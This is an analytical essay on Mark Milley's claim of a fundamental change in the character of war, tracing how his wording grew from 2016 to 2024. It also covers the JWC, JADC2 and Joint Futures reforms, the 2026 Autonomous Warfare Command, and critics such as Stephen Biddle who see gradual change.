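# Mark Milley's thesis of a fundamental change in the character of war

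## What Milley claims, and how the claim grew from 2016 to 2024

Mark Milley is a retired American general who was Chief of Staff of the US Army from 2015 to 2019. He was then Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's highest-ranking officer and the president's principal military adviser, from October 2019 until he retired in September 2023. In both posts he argued that sensors, precision munitions (guided weapons that need fewer shots to hit a target), robotics and artificial intelligence are changing how wars are fought, and by 2023 he called the change the largest in recorded history. He used the argument to press for the Joint Warfighting Concept, a largely classified statement of how the American services should fight a major power together, and for Joint All-Domain Command and Control, a project to link the services' sensors, commanders and weapons through shared data.

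The thesis depends on a distinction between the nature of war and its character, for which Milley invokes the Prussian general and military theorist Carl von Clausewitz. In *Strategic Inflection Point*, published in *Joint Force Quarterly* in July 2023, Milley (2023) describes the nature of war as a violent contest of wills for political ends, full of fear, friction, uncertainty and chance, and holds that it never changes. The character of war, which is how and where people fight and with what weapons and technologies, changes often. In *Innovation and National Security*, the printed version of a May 2023 speech, Milley (2023) adds that it changes fundamentally only "once in a while", and that the present is one of those times. He offers no formal test for telling a fundamental change from an ordinary one. The closest he comes is in the July article, where he lists what any force must do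 on a battlefield (see, shoot, move, communicate, protect and sustain itself) and asserts that all of these are now changing.

### From being seen to being hit

The July article sets out the reasoning most fully, beginning with why forces will find it harder to hide. Milley expects the next war to take place under so many sensors, backed by so much computing power, that forces will have few chances to stay out of sight. The information will come from military satellites and drones, but also from commercial satellite imagery and data on people's movements. In speeches, he likes to point out that his listeners' fitness trackers, GPS watches and iPhones are sensors too. In May 2023 he said that sensors can detect anyone, anywhere on the Earth's surface, at any time. The article makes the weaker claim that sensing will "minimize the opportunity" to hide.

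Precision munitions let an enemy hit what he can see, and the United States no longer has them largely to itself. Garamone (2020) recounts their history in *Milley Makes Case for U.S. Military Keeping Up With Global, Technology Changes*, a report on Milley's talk to the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank. Thousands of sorties over North Vietnam failed to knock out its supply bridges until television-guided weapons arrived, and by the Gulf War of 1991 people spoke of choosing which window a bomb went through. By 2020 Milley considered such weapons "almost ubiquitous" among significant powers. The July article adds cheap drones and loitering munitions, which circle over an area until a target appears.

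Before a sighting can lead to a strike, someone has to sift the data, recognise a target, choose a weapon and give the order. American officers call the network of sensors, decision-makers and weapons that does this a kill web. Milley expects AI to shorten the first part of the process, in which raw data becomes a known target, and faster munitions to shorten the last. A unit survives if it can move before the process ends. A headquarters can stay where it is overnight if the enemy needs a day, but when he needs only a few minutes even a vehicle at full speed may not get clear, which is why Milley writes that the fastest platforms will "seem slow". Breaking Defense's *Miserable, Disobedient & Victorious* quotes an October 2016 speech in which he gave soldiers who stay in one place two or three hours to live.

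His ideas about organisation follow from this. Forces should be small, so that sensors have more trouble finding them, and widely dispersed, so that no single strike destroys much. They should keep moving, so that the enemy's information about their position soon goes out of date. They must still be able to come together, or at least concentrate their fire, for a decisive blow. Lopez (2016), in *Milley*, an Army report of the October 2016 speech, describes what this would mean for soldiers used to Iraq and Afghanistan. They would no longer have huge bases such as Bagram, and they would routinely be surrounded. Units would carry little besides water, food, ammunition and fuel, might print their own spare parts, and would often depend on robotic convoys for resupply.

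Dispersed units also lose touch with their headquarters, and Milley assumes that an enemy will jam or hack whatever links remain, perhaps for weeks. He therefore argues for mission command, the practice of telling subordinates the aim and letting them decide how to achieve it. The idea was already in Army doctrine, but he complained that the Army micromanaged in practice. Lopez (2017), in *Future warfare requires 'disciplined disobedience,' Army chief says*, reports his example of a young officer ordered to seize Hill 101 in order to destroy the enemy. If the officer finds the enemy on Hill 102, he should take Hill 102 without calling back to ask.

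Milley tells his forces that they can hardly hide, yet he also asks them to master camouflage, concealment and deception. These positions are consistent only if detection is uncertain, so that a small moving unit is harder to find and hit in time than a large stationary one. If sensors always found everyone, as his looser statements suggest, there would be little point in dispersing. His reasoning holds under the more careful version of the claim, but how far it applies depends on how well sensors work against an opponent who tries to defeat them.

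In the May 2023 speech, Milley holds that seeing and shooting "in and of themselves" amount to a fundamental change, and only then adds robotics and AI. Robotics allows aircraft, ships and tanks to operate with smaller crews or none. In the July article, robotics and 3D printing also change supply. AI speeds up decisions, which Milley explains through the OODA loop (observe, orient, decide, act), in which the side that completes the loop faster has the advantage. His example is Napoleon, who was up at two in the morning writing orders and whose marshals were attacking before the British had finished their tea. Garamone's *Milley Makes Case for Rules-Based Order, Deterrence in New Era* covers a speech at the National Press Club in Washington in which Milley cites Sun Tzu instead, saying that AI will let a commander see both himself and his enemy, and process information at speeds no human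 mind can match.

Someone who doubts that AI will perform well in battle can therefore still accept the core of the thesis, because Milley bases it on sensors and guided weapons, which armies already have in large numbers. His larger claims are harder to support from this core, because they depend on AI and robots doing things they have not yet done.

### The precedent of the 1930s

Milley dates the last fundamental change to the years between the two world wars, when tracked and wheeled vehicles, aircraft, and radio matured. Radio let commanders coordinate the other two. Britain, France, Germany, the Soviet Union, Japan and the United States all had access to these technologies. In his account, only the German Wehrmacht initially made the best use of all three together, in the style of attack that became known as blitzkrieg, and Germany used it to overrun Europe in 18 months.

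Milley argues that owning the technology gave no country an edge, because every great power owned it. The edge went to the country that first combined the technologies and fitted its training, doctrine and organisation to them. In December 2020 he expected whichever country does this with the new technologies to have "a decisive advantage in the next conflict". He had narrowed the prediction by June 2023, when he told NPR that the decisive advantage would come "at the beginning" of the next conflict (Michigan Public, *The U.S.' top general reflects on the changing face of war*, 2023).

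The narrower version fits the precedent better, since Germany lost. Milley acknowledges this and credits the industrial strength of the United States and the Soviet Union. He takes the 1930s to show that the first country to combine new technologies can win the opening campaigns and do enormous harm before others catch up. The Allies had time to build tanks and aircraft, but he doubts that the United States would get another 18 months to do the same.

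In October 2016 Milley used 1914 as his precedent instead of 1940. Armies that had grown up with signal flags, rifled muskets and horses then faced radios, machine guns and tanks, and nations marched to their destruction, in his words, "blind to the changes in war". France and Britain in 1940 had the new machines but had organised them less well than Germany, which makes their example more useful to a Chairman who wants to reorganise the services. Milley used it throughout 2023.

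### How the wording grew

Milley was already using the central phrase in June 2016. *Is the US Army Ready for a Shocking Technological Revolution*, in The National Interest, reported that he said at the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington that armies were "on the cusp of a fundamental change in the character of ground warfare". He compared the change to the rifling of the musket, the machine gun or the move from horses to vehicles. In October he repeated the claim to an Army audience. Defense News reported that he expected no radical shifts in the Army's doctrine, equipment or organisation for ten years, a qualification that later versions of the claim dropped.

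*Changing nature of war won't change our purpose* (Milley, 2016), an article from that same October, already describes war as a whole, not just armies, as on the "cusp" of change. It also gives a wider set of causes, including geopolitics and demographics as well as technology. In his speeches of those years, Milley also emphasized the growth of cities, where he expected the Army to do much of its fighting. The July 2023 article keeps the geopolitics but omits the cities.

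Milley varied the tense he used to describe the change. In August 2019, when he handed over the Army, he said that the character of war "has changed", according to *Milley discusses Army changes as he passes authority* (Garamone, 2019). That report made only a modest comparison, that the changes were as great as those soldiers faced after Vietnam. At Brookings in December 2020, he again described the change as under way, and he now had a short argument for it. The ability to see and the ability to hit at range, "just those two alone", indicated a fundamental change. He was still guarded about robots, saying that tank units without crews and carrier groups without sailors were theoretically possible, but that he was not saying they would happen.

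Milley had dropped that caution by 21 May 2022, when he addressed the graduating class at West Point, the US Army's academy. He told the cadets that they would fight with robotic tanks, ships and aircraft, according to Military Times' *Milley tells West Point cadets technology will transform war* (2022). Fox News' *Gen. Milley warns West Point graduates of 'increasing' risk of global war* quotes him as saying that the change was happening "right now, at this very moment". He used a superlative here too, but about AI; FrontPage Magazine, a site hostile to Milley, quotes him as saying that AI was bringing the most profound change ever.

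Milley made a plainer case in March 2023, when he testified to the House subcommittee that drafts the defence budget. MilitarySpot's *Joint Force Is at 'Inflection Point'* (2023), which reprints the Pentagon's news report, does not contain the words "character of war", but it gives the familiar list of technologies: long-range precision fires, hypersonic weapons, quantum computing, AI, robotics and pervasive sensors. Milley told the members that the force stood at an inflection point with "very little margin to waste", and that they should pay for present readiness and modernisation together.

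Milley made the claim in its strongest form in 2023. On 9 May, at a conference in memory of the former defence secretary Ash Carter, he called the change the largest "throughout all of human recorded history". He said much the same at the National Press Club at the end of June, and the subtitle of the July article calls this the most historically significant and fundamental change in the character of war.

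Milley's evidence had grown much less than his claim. In the May speech he relied on sensors and long-range precision, as he had in the Brookings talk two and a half years earlier, and said more about AI. The war in Ukraine had begun in between, but in June 2023 he described it as showing only small "snippets" of the change. Calling the change the largest in history ranks it above gunpowder and nuclear weapons, but Milley doesn't make that comparison in either the speech or the article. The only earlier change he examines in either is that of the 1930s. He gives reasons for thinking that sensing has no precedent, but none for thinking that its effect on war is bigger than any before it, so the ranking is best read as emphasis.

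The July article was his farewell statement of the thesis. It ends by noting that he would leave that autumn, after nearly 44 years in uniform, and by demanding one last time that the military change how it does business "now". *US Constitution at center of military transfer of responsibility ceremony* (Garamone, 2023) describes his speech at his retirement ceremony on 29 September as being about the oath that American soldiers take to the Constitution, the troops who served in Afghanistan and the operations of his four years as Chairman. It does not mention the changing character of war.

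After retiring, Milley still used the superlative when he spoke. Axios' *Gen. Mark Milley says we are amidst "the most fundamental change"* (2024) reports that he told an Axios event in the summer of 2024 that the world was in the midst of "the most fundamental change". MOAA's *One-Third of the Military Could Be Robotic by 2039*, on the same event, reports that he called it the biggest such shift in human history, now caused by AI and robotics. He also reused an older phrase that June, when, according to MeriTalk, he saw the world "on the cusp" of a pilotless air force and a sailorless navy.

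### The article with Eric Schmidt

Milley's longest statement since retiring is more measured. In *America Isn't Ready for the Wars of the Future* (*Foreign Affairs*, September/October 2024), Milley and Schmidt write that the character of war is changing "both rapidly and fundamentally", and that the present shifts will have a far greater effect than earlier ones. They do not call the change the largest in history. They also now hedge the claim that the nature of war is fixed, calling it "arguably" immutable. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, is a longtime investor in defence technology, as the article discloses. The article recommends that the Pentagon buy more from young companies of the sort he invests in.

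It mainly adds an argument about cost. A simple drone that its pilot steers through an onboard camera can cost $500, and ten of them, worth $5,000 together, can immobilise a $10 million Russian tank. Defending against such weapons is expensive even when it works. Milley and Schmidt put the cost of Iran's drone and missile attack on Israel in April 2024 at no more than $100 million, and that of the American and Israeli effort to intercept it at over $2 billion. Low prices also bring in new combatants, such as the Houthis in Yemen, who struck ships in the Red Sea, and the militias in Myanmar that turned commercial drones against the junta's air force. In 2016 Milley had worried mostly about states with advanced radars, air defences and long-range missiles, and about the buyers they might sell them to. By 2024 the threat he described included weapons that a militia could build from shop-bought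 parts.

Milley also gives AI a larger role than he did in 2023. It speeds up decisions, helps drones avoid obstacles and pick out possible targets, and could simulate a planned operation thousands of times beforehand. He expects ground robots to lead the first phase of any future war. He also returns to urban combat, this time as a reason to send small robots into the streets ahead of soldiers.

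The rest of the article repeats familiar points about small mobile units, leaders who decide for themselves, and Germany in the 1930s. Milley and Schmidt go further on Germany, arguing that its early lead could have proved decisive had it run its industry better or built an atomic bomb first. The article ends with the idea that nobody will get the future exactly right and the task is to get it less wrong than the enemy, which Milley borrowed from the military historian Michael Howard and had used in 2016 and July 2023. In an interview about the article, which Connecticut Public's *Why the US isn't ready for the wars of the future* carried, he said the change was "not here in full yet" and compared the wars in Ukraine and Gaza to movie trailers. That is much closer to his 2016 description of a change on the cusp than to his language in his last summer in office.

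### Human control of AI weapons

In the June 2023 NPR interview, Milley said that American policy on military AI was "to ensure that humans remain in the decision-making loop", and that adversaries developing the same technology did not necessarily share that policy. He thought international agreements might limit some uses, as arms control had limited other powerful weapons. His reason, which goes back to Clausewitz, was that the nature of war assumes that human beings are making the decisions.

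This fits poorly with the rest of the thesis. If human decision belongs to the nature of war, and the nature of war cannot change, nobody should need a policy to protect it. Yet Milley and Schmidt think that China, which at the time of writing barred AI from making choices in live operations, may one day allow this, and that other states may too. Perhaps that is the reason for the "arguably". War waged by machines could still be an attempt by one group of people to impose its will on another, which is the part of Clausewitz that Milley quotes most. But the fear and confusion of the people making decisions, which he also counts as part of war's nature, would be harder to find in such a war.

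The 2024 article calls for strict controls on American systems, which should be able to tell military targets from civilian ones, undergo continuous testing in realistic conditions, and stay "under human command". It also says Washington should press other countries to adopt the same rules and use economic restrictions against those that refuse. "Under human command" is a looser phrase than "in the loop", since an officer can command a weapon that chooses its own targets. But one of the article's own cases suggests that having a person in the loop may not provide much control either. The Israeli military used an AI program called Lavender to identify suspected militants in Gaza, and the article cites a report by *+972 Magazine* that people spent about 20 seconds authorising each attack. That leaves little time to question the program. The article contrasts this case with the Soviet false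 alarm of 1983, when a warning system mistook reflected light for incoming missiles and the person processing the alert correctly judged that it was wrong.

Milley has not returned to the subject in every later speech. At Brown University in October 2025, he talked about Russia, China and threats to the order at home, according to Watson School's *Fmr. Joint Chiefs of Staff chairman assesses domestic, global orders* (2025). The Pentagon still uses his vocabulary. General Dan Caine, the Chairman in 2026, said in April of that year that autonomous weapons would be a "key and essential part of everything we do", according to Defense One's *Autonomous weapons will be 'key part' of US warfare* (2026). He added that the force was still thinking through how to apply the technology to drones and to command. *US military must adapt as formations will be 'hunted' by autonomous systems* (Stassis, 2026)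 reports that Caine said in September that AI and autonomous systems were changing the character of war.

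## The reforms Milley drew from it, and what became of them

A force that spreads out to survive and then combines its fire to win needs things that no American service can supply alone, and Milley backed three reforms to provide them. The Joint Warfighting Concept (JWC) would give units a shared idea of how to fight, since they will often be out of contact. Joint All-Domain Command and Control (JADC2) would let them pass a target from one service's sensor to another's weapon before the target moves. A Joint Futures organisation would design the future force and make sure that what the services buy works together, since each plans its own purchases years ahead. The concept became doctrine and JADC2 is partly built, but the organisation never became the command Milley had in mind.

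### The Joint Warfighting Concept

In the July 2023 article, Milley describes four years of work on the concept, which would have begun in about 2019. He traces it to AirLand Battle, the Army's plan in the 1970s and 1980s for fighting a larger Soviet army in Europe. Planners who had studied the Arab-Israeli war of October 1973 wanted to win the first battles on the ground while precision air strikes hit the Soviet forces coming up behind. AirLand Battle brought the Army and Air Force together, but it gave the Navy little to do and did not settle who was responsible for long-range fires. The new concept was meant to cover land, sea, air, space and cyberspace at once.

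The Pentagon tried its first version in a war game in October 2020, and the following July General John Hyten, then Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs, said that "it failed miserably". According to C4ISRNET's *Hyten explains new acquisition directives to industry*, the American side in a fictional confrontation with China tried to do what it had done for 20 years, only better. The red team, which played the enemy, had studied American methods for just as long and "ran rings around us".

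Hyten blamed the failure mainly on the American players' assumption that they would have information everywhere, as their forces had since the Gulf War. Defense One (2021) quotes him asking what happens if "right from the beginning that information is not available". He also blamed the plan's lack of a scheme for bringing forces together to strike and separating them to survive, according to Defense News' *Hyten explains new acquisition directives to industry* (2021). Milley had been telling soldiers to disperse since 2016, so the first joint concept written during his chairmanship lacked one of his central ideas.

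The public knows this game only through Hyten, who was using it to press for change. A single game can expose a bad assumption, but it can't show how often a plan would fail. But other officers gave similar warnings. The War Zone's *Joint Chiefs seek a new warfighting paradigm after devastating losses* quotes Air Force general Clint Hinote, who expected the United States to "lose fast" in games of a Chinese attack on Taiwan unless it changed course.

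The Joint Chiefs rebuilt the concept around "expanded maneuver." Vergun (2021), in *DOD Focuses on Aspirational Challenges in Future Warfighting*, presents this as a way to deter China and Russia, and Breaking Defense reported a new emphasis on space and cyberspace. Hyten also gave the services four directives, on supplying forces under attack, joint fires, JADC2 and information advantage. The War Zone noted that most of these built on existing projects. Two of the four still depend on information getting through, which the red team had prevented. The revised concept addresses the defeat only if the new links survive an attack or units can fight without them.

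By June 2023 the concept had reached version 3.0, and Milley considered it mature enough to turn into doctrine, MeriTalk reported. Unlike a concept, which proposes how to fight with forces that may not exist yet, doctrine guides existing forces. Milley expected the new Joint Publication 1, the services' senior doctrinal text, that August, and thought it would take about two years to update the documents below it to match.

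### What the published tenets add

Milley's article lists seven tenets, each in a sentence or two. The first, an integrated force that plans and communicates with allies, underlies the others. Another, expanded maneuver, addresses the difficulty of hiding by extending movement from land, sea and air to space, cyberspace, the electromagnetic spectrum and the "cognitive realm". A unit might then escape by driving away, jamming a sensor or fooling the sensor's operator.

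Pulsed operations seem to correspond to the moment when a dispersed force combines for a decisive attack. The published definition is much vaguer and would fit almost any attack in history, since it covers the deliberate use of strength to create or exploit an advantage. Global fires build on the spread of precision weapons. They would combine missiles with non-lethal means such as jamming, across regions that normally have separate commanders.

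Information advantage reflects Milley's belief that AI and data analysis will let one side decide faster. Integrated command is the concept's term for what JADC2 should make possible. Resilient logistics responds to his warning that units can no longer depend on large, safe bases.

Most of this describes what a commander would like to be able to do. The full concept may explain how, but it is largely classified. Outsiders cannot check which bases, missiles and allies it assumes, or whether the country could produce enough weapons to carry it out. They also cannot see the list of "Concept Required Capabilities" that the Pentagon drew from it to guide purchases. The first version lost to a capable opponent. Milley says that war games and experiments shaped the third version, from 2023, but he does not report their results, so the public cannot tell whether it would win.

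### How JADC2 is meant to work

Suppose an Air Force drone over the Pacific detects an enemy warship, and the best-placed weapon is a Marine missile launcher on an island.

1. The drone's radar yields a position, course, speed and time. Its software has to put these into a form that Marine software can read, along with how uncertain they are and who may see them. This is where data standards matter. Without them, someone has to read the numbers off one screen and type them into another.
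2. The message travels by radio or satellite. If the enemy jams one route, the network has to find another.
3. At a command post, AI compares the sighting with reports from satellites and ships. It has to work out whether three reports describe three ships or one, and what kind of ship it is.
4. Other software lists the launchers within range, the missiles they have left and how long each would take to hit. An officer with authority over the launcher chooses and approves.
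5. The order goes out in the launcher's own format. The ship is still moving, so the drone keeps sending new positions until the missile's seeker can find the target itself.

AI can shorten the third and fourth steps from many minutes to seconds, but this helps little if the message arrives late or the launcher cannot read it.

The Pentagon's JADC2 strategy, which it summarised publicly in March 2022, reduced the sequence to "sense, make sense, and act". It called for common data standards, networks that still work under jamming, and better sharing with allies. The services kept building their own parts, including the Army's Project Convergence, the Navy's Project Overmatch and the Air Force's Advanced Battle Management System. In January 2023 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, found that the Pentagon had not yet identified which existing systems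 would contribute to JADC2 or what it still had to develop.

In February 2024, Deputy Defense Secretary Kathleen Hicks announced a first working version of the project. It was by then called CJADC2, with a C for "combined" to include allies. Hicks described it as a mix of software, connected data and ways of operating, developed through a series of experiments. In April 2025 the auditors found that the department still had no overall framework for guiding its investments or measuring its progress, and no regular way of sharing lessons from the experiments. Both accounts can be true, because some headquarters could have useful software while the department as a whole did not know how much progress it had made.

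The work continues in 2026. The AI Acceleration Strategy of the War Department, as the Pentagon now calls itself, includes projects for AI "battle management agents" and for turning intelligence into weapons faster. The Army is building its own Next Generation Command and Control system. At an event called Operation Jailbreak, it also asked suppliers of air-defence and counter-drone equipment to open their software interfaces so that other companies' products could connect. Lieutenant General Edmond Brown told senators that the Army had gained access to the interfaces of 78 of 80 vendors, according to the Senate Armed Services Committee's *To Receive Testimony on Army Force Modernization* (2026).

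That is progress, but much remained to be done four years after the strategy. Engineers still have to build, test and protect each connection that an open interface makes possible. Jesse Tolleson, an Army acquisition official, admitted at the same hearing that everybody talked about open systems but the Army had not yet fully put them into practice. The problem had become pressing in the war with Iran, when the Army needed to connect older equipment quickly. The defence bill that the Senate Armed Services Committee drafted in June 2026 would make contractors justify restrictions on technical data.

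### Central control and mission command

Milley writes that micromanagement from the top "will be ineffective", and he had earlier complained that Army leaders micromanaged. Yet his tenets call for "seamless" command across all domains, and the links that let a small unit call for help also let a distant general see what the unit sees and tell it what to do.

Milley sees mission command and JADC2 as complementary. In his article he notes that a 2012 concept called for mission command but did not mention JADC2, which he treats as a gap. The argument for combining them is that a lieutenant can use initiative better when he knows where friends and enemies are and can call on weapons his own unit lacks, and that when the links fail, he still knows his commander's aim and can act on it. Air Force doctrine calls this arrangement centralised command, distributed control and decentralised execution.

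This answer is more convincing for information than for weapons, because many units can share one picture of the battlefield but only one can use a given missile. If long-range missiles are scarce and several regions want them, somebody senior has to choose, and global fires would make such choices more common. Commanders could settle some of them beforehand, for instance by letting junior officers fire a fixed number of missiles at certain kinds of target. Without such rules, a unit that loses contact also loses access to the weapons JADC2 was supposed to give it. Whether the classified concept contains them is not public.

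### The Joint Futures organisation

Milley did not think a concept would change what the services buy. Since 1986 the Joint Requirements Oversight Council, chaired by the Vice Chairman, had decided which military needs were valid. In practice, combatant commands reported gaps and the services proposed ways to fill them. Milley credits the council with paying more attention to the future after 2019, but he compares the Joint Force to a team that lacks a coach with the authority to hold it accountable.

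Milley's proposed Joint Futures organisation would study how wars might be fought beyond the Pentagon's five-year spending plan. It would write joint concepts, test them in war games and experiments, and involve allies from the start of a design. Its leader would be the senior advocate for the future force in Pentagon decisions. Milley had asked for a coach with authority, but the article does not give the leader control of any service's budget and describes the organisation as collaborating with the services on concepts, so the leader would have to rely largely on persuasion.

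His model was Army Futures Command, which the Army created in 2018 while he was its chief of staff. It put a four-star general in charge of describing future war, developing concepts, running experiments and writing requirements. Milley calls it "proof" that such an organisation can bring change, and contrasts it with cancelled Army programmes such as the Comanche helicopter and the Crusader howitzer. He was judging his own creation after only five years, and the article names no weapon that the command had delivered.

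In June 2023, according to MeriTalk, a small team in the Joint Staff was already studying options for the new body. Milley called this an "embryonic beginning", thought it might lead to a unified command, and was confident that his successor would continue the work. His successor, General Charles Q. Brown Jr., served for less than 17 months before President Trump dismissed him in February 2025. The unified command was never created. Peniston (2026), in *Hegseth plans 'Autonomous Warfare Command'*, counts the command announced in September 2026 as the military's twelfth combatant command, and the other eleven all existed before Milley made his proposal.

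The Army has since given up the model. In October 2025 it merged Army Futures Command with the headquarters responsible for training and doctrine to form the Transformation and Training Command. At the June 2026 hearing, General Brown, its acting commander, defended the merger by comparing the command to an assembly line with a single owner for the first time. A subordinate headquarters, Futures and Concepts Command, now designs the force and has cut the number of Army organisations that write requirements from 46 to nine. The merger may well help new equipment and training arrive together, but Milley had wanted a senior leader concerned only with the future, and the commander is now also responsible for recruiting and training. The command has also had little stability, since Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth removed its first commander, General David Hodne, after six months.

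Hegseth also changed the joint requirements process. In a November 2025 speech, which Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Hegseth* reported was mainly about speed, he promised to overhaul how the Pentagon defines what it needs. Wichita Liberty's *Pentagon Transformation*, an AI-assisted summary of the speech, adds that he cancelled the Joint Capabilities Integration and Development System, the procedure behind the council's approvals, which he said took 300 days just to approve documents. Three new decision forums were to replace it. An August 2025 memo had already ordered the change and told the council to stop approving most service requirements and instead rank the Joint Force's main operational problems.

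Starting from joint problems is close to what Milley wanted, but he had also relied on the council to turn the concept into requirements and to check that new equipment came with the right people, training and doctrine. The new process may be faster, but the council has less power to stop a service from buying something that does not fit.

### Autonomous Warfare Command

In April 2026 Hegseth told Congress that a "sub-unified" command for drones and robots, which would sit beneath an existing command, was coming soon, according to DefenseScoop's *SAWC*. In June the Senate committee went further and proposed a full combatant command under a four-star general. DefenseScoop's *NDAA 27* describes its special powers over testing and limited powers to buy equipment. The Air & Space Forces Association, which speaks for airmen and the Space Force, objected in *AFA Opposes Proposed Robotic and Autonomous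 Command* (2026) that the new command would "greatly complicate" how all the services develop, buy and use unmanned systems.

On 30 September Hegseth announced Autonomous Warfare Command, or AutoWarCom. *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that it will have a four-star commander and "service-like authorities", and that it will "fuse procurement with operations". The nearest existing example is Special Operations Command, which buys some of its own equipment and prepares forces for combat. A team called Project Agincourt will test the arrangement over the next year, and the services will create new career paths for specialists in autonomous weapons. Each service will also set up its own component of the command (Myers and Tucker, 2026, *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss 'generational change' of Autonomous Warfare Command*). The Army responded a day after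 the announcement by ordering the creation of a Futures and Autonomous Systems Command (Scanlon, 2026, *US Army to stand up command for unmanned and autonomous warfare*).

AutoWarCom is not yet a working command. Its target date is 1 October 2027, and Hegseth first needs legislation and money from Congress. The start-up funds were to come from a budget bill whose passage was already in doubt in October, according to Myers (2026), in *Funding, force-structure issues could hinder Hegseth's new autonomous command*. After the Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, she warned that the project could crumble without funding (Myers (2026), in *Cancellations, investigations, and even impeachment could be ahead under Democratic Congress*). The Pentagon has also been inconsistent. Associated Press' *Hegseth announces a new drone command and cuts to 20% of generals* (2026) notes that the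 Army had recently ordered a drone unit in Europe to become an ordinary infantry battalion again.

Hegseth justified the command by saying that Ukraine had shown the need for a system built to adapt. He did not present the command as Milley's idea, and it differs considerably from Joint Futures, which would have covered every kind of weapon without buying or operating any. AutoWarCom is to buy and operate weapons, but only autonomous and robotic ones.

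Milley's example from the 1930s can support either side of the argument over a separate command. Germany's success in combining its new weapons suggests developing drones alongside everything else. But new weapons need money and officers whose careers depend on them, and the existing services may be slow to provide either. The service components could help combine dedicated support for drones with integration into the wider force, if the services give them real influence over how the rest of the force trains and fights.

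A separate study announced the same day, Project Meridian, comes closer to Milley's idea of looking far ahead. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, is commissioning it, and its directors are Elon Musk of SpaceX, Palmer Luckey of the weapons company Anduril, and the former House Speaker Newt Gingrich. Musk's and Luckey's companies could sell the Pentagon what the study recommends. Neither Meridian nor AutoWarCom, as announced, includes the part of Joint Futures that Milley called most important, a senior leader to speak for the whole future force when the Pentagon decides what to buy.

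## Those who think he overstates it, and those who think he understates it

### The case for gradual change

Stephen Biddle, a political scientist at Columbia University, thinks that people who see a revolution in Ukraine focus too much on the weapons and too little on how soldiers respond to them. His 2004 book *Military Power* traces this response to the last years of the First World War, when armies learned to survive modern artillery and machine guns. Attackers stopped advancing in lines and moved in small groups between pieces of cover while their own guns forced the defenders to shelter. Defenders dug in, spread out in depth and kept troops in reserve. Armies also learned to use combined arms, with infantry, tanks and artillery making up for each other's weaknesses. In Biddle's theory, an army that does all this well suffers far less from a new weapon than the weapon's range and accuracy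 would suggest.

Dispersion explains part of this. A shell that kills everyone within a certain distance will hit ten soldiers if all ten are standing there, but on average only one if they have spread over ten times the ground. Cover and concealment reduce the toll further.

Biddle's *Why new tech hasn't revolutionized warfare in Ukraine* (Military Times, 2023) covers the first year and a half of the war, in which Russia and Ukraine each lost more than half of the tanks they started with. Few people concluded that the tank was obsolete after heavy losses in the world wars. Germany lost 113% of its opening stock in 1943 and 122% in 1944, which was possible because its factories kept building more, and the Soviet Union lost 109% and 80% in the same years. At Amiens in 1918, Britain lost 98% of its tanks in four days.

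Biddle's second comparison concerns artillery, historically the biggest killer. He takes the Ukrainian defence ministry's estimate of Russian casualties and assumes that artillery caused 85% of them. That gives about eight casualties per hundred rounds fired, even with drones finding the targets, compared with about three in the Second World War and two in the First. He describes the rise as almost linear, at roughly 0.05 extra casualties per hundred rounds each year.

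The ministry has reasons to overcount, and a lower count would strengthen Biddle's case. The trend is weaker evidence than it looks because it rests on three points, with none between 1945 and 2022, so it cannot show whether the rise was steady or came in a jump at the end. Tank losses are also hard to interpret because they depend on how commanders use their tanks. An army that keeps its tanks back because drones are watching the front will lose fewer of them, and the low figure will partly reflect how dangerous the front has become.

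Milley could accept all of Biddle's numbers. He tells soldiers to disperse and conceal themselves, and he writes that Ukraine has shown that technology alone does not guarantee success. Biddle measures what weapons do to armies that have already adapted, and Milley looks at how much armies must change. If a force has to scatter and give up its large headquarters to keep its losses at the level of 1944, Biddle can call the result evolution while Milley calls it a fundamental change. They still disagree about policy, because Biddle thinks the usual updates to doctrine and equipment are enough.

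Biddle's *How Russia Stopped Ukraine's Momentum* attributes the failure of Ukraine's 2023 summer offensive to deep, prepared defences of a kind that attackers have struggled to break for more than a century. Breakthroughs require defences that are shallow, badly supplied or held by troops unwilling to fight, as Russia's were around Kyiv, Kharkiv and Kherson in 2022.

In *What Military Revolution?*, written after the summer of 2025, the retired Marine colonel Greenwood defines a revolution in military affairs as a combination of new technology, operational concepts and organisation that gives a force a great advantage over a particular enemy. He finds no such advantage in Ukraine, where neither side can break through, and cites the historian Lawrence Freedman's warning that the drone war there may depend on a static front that other wars will not have. Antonio Salinas and Jason LeVay proclaimed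 a drone revolution in May 2025 but have since become more cautious. In *Is the Age of Drones Really the Age of Poor Maneuver?* (2026), they consider whether drones dominate because the armies facing them manoeuvre badly. They borrow the idea from the historian Jeremy Black, who suggested that the age of cavalry was really the age of bad infantry.

In April, the Carnegie Endowment (2026) reached the opposite conclusion, that the trends in Ukraine together amount to a revolution in military affairs, which it describes as a structural shift in warfare. Two armies can both go through such a shift without either gaining an edge, so the same stalemate can be compatible with a revolution on Carnegie's definition even if it counts against one on Greenwood's. In *“We Fight Differently” Is Not a Plan*, Andreasen (2026) writes that living in Kyiv and watching Ukrainians use drones convinced him that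 the US Army would struggle. He is replying to those who expect American forces to avoid Ukraine's problems by fighting in their own way.

### Is it the largest in history?

To rank the present change above every earlier one, Milley would need a measure that applies to all of them, and he doesn't offer one. According to the 315th Airlift Wing, he said that the present ability to see and to hit at range "has never existed before." That would make the change new, but not necessarily bigger than earlier ones, since many small changes are also new.

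Which change in war ranks as the largest depends on the measure. If the measure is the destruction a single weapon can cause, nuclear weapons rank first by far. Greenwood measures how much a force improves relative to its enemy, so a change can count without new technology. His example is the French *levée en masse*, the mass conscription that tripled the size of the army in less than a year. Today's change would rank low on this measure so far, because both sides in Ukraine have the new weapons.

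Milley's best argument that the present change is the largest is its breadth, since he holds that all six of his battlefield functions, from seeing and shooting to sustaining a force, are changing at once. Gunpowder transformed shooting and fortification but did much less for communication, and it took centuries to spread. Industrial war is a harder comparison because all six functions changed then too. Between about 1850 and 1918, armies acquired railways to move and supply them, the telegraph and then radio, machine guns and quick-firing artillery, aircraft to observe from, and trench systems and armour for protection. His list can therefore support the claim that the present change is fundamental, but not that it is the largest.

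Nuclear weapons raise a different problem, because their main effect may have been on whether great powers fight each other at all. Milley gives two main reasons why great powers have not fought each other since 1945, the international order and American military dominance, and does not name nuclear weapons as one. He could answer that the character of war concerns how people fight, and that armies have fought without nuclear weapons since 1945. That is a fair use of his definition, but it rules out one of the strongest rivals to the change he describes without comparing the two.

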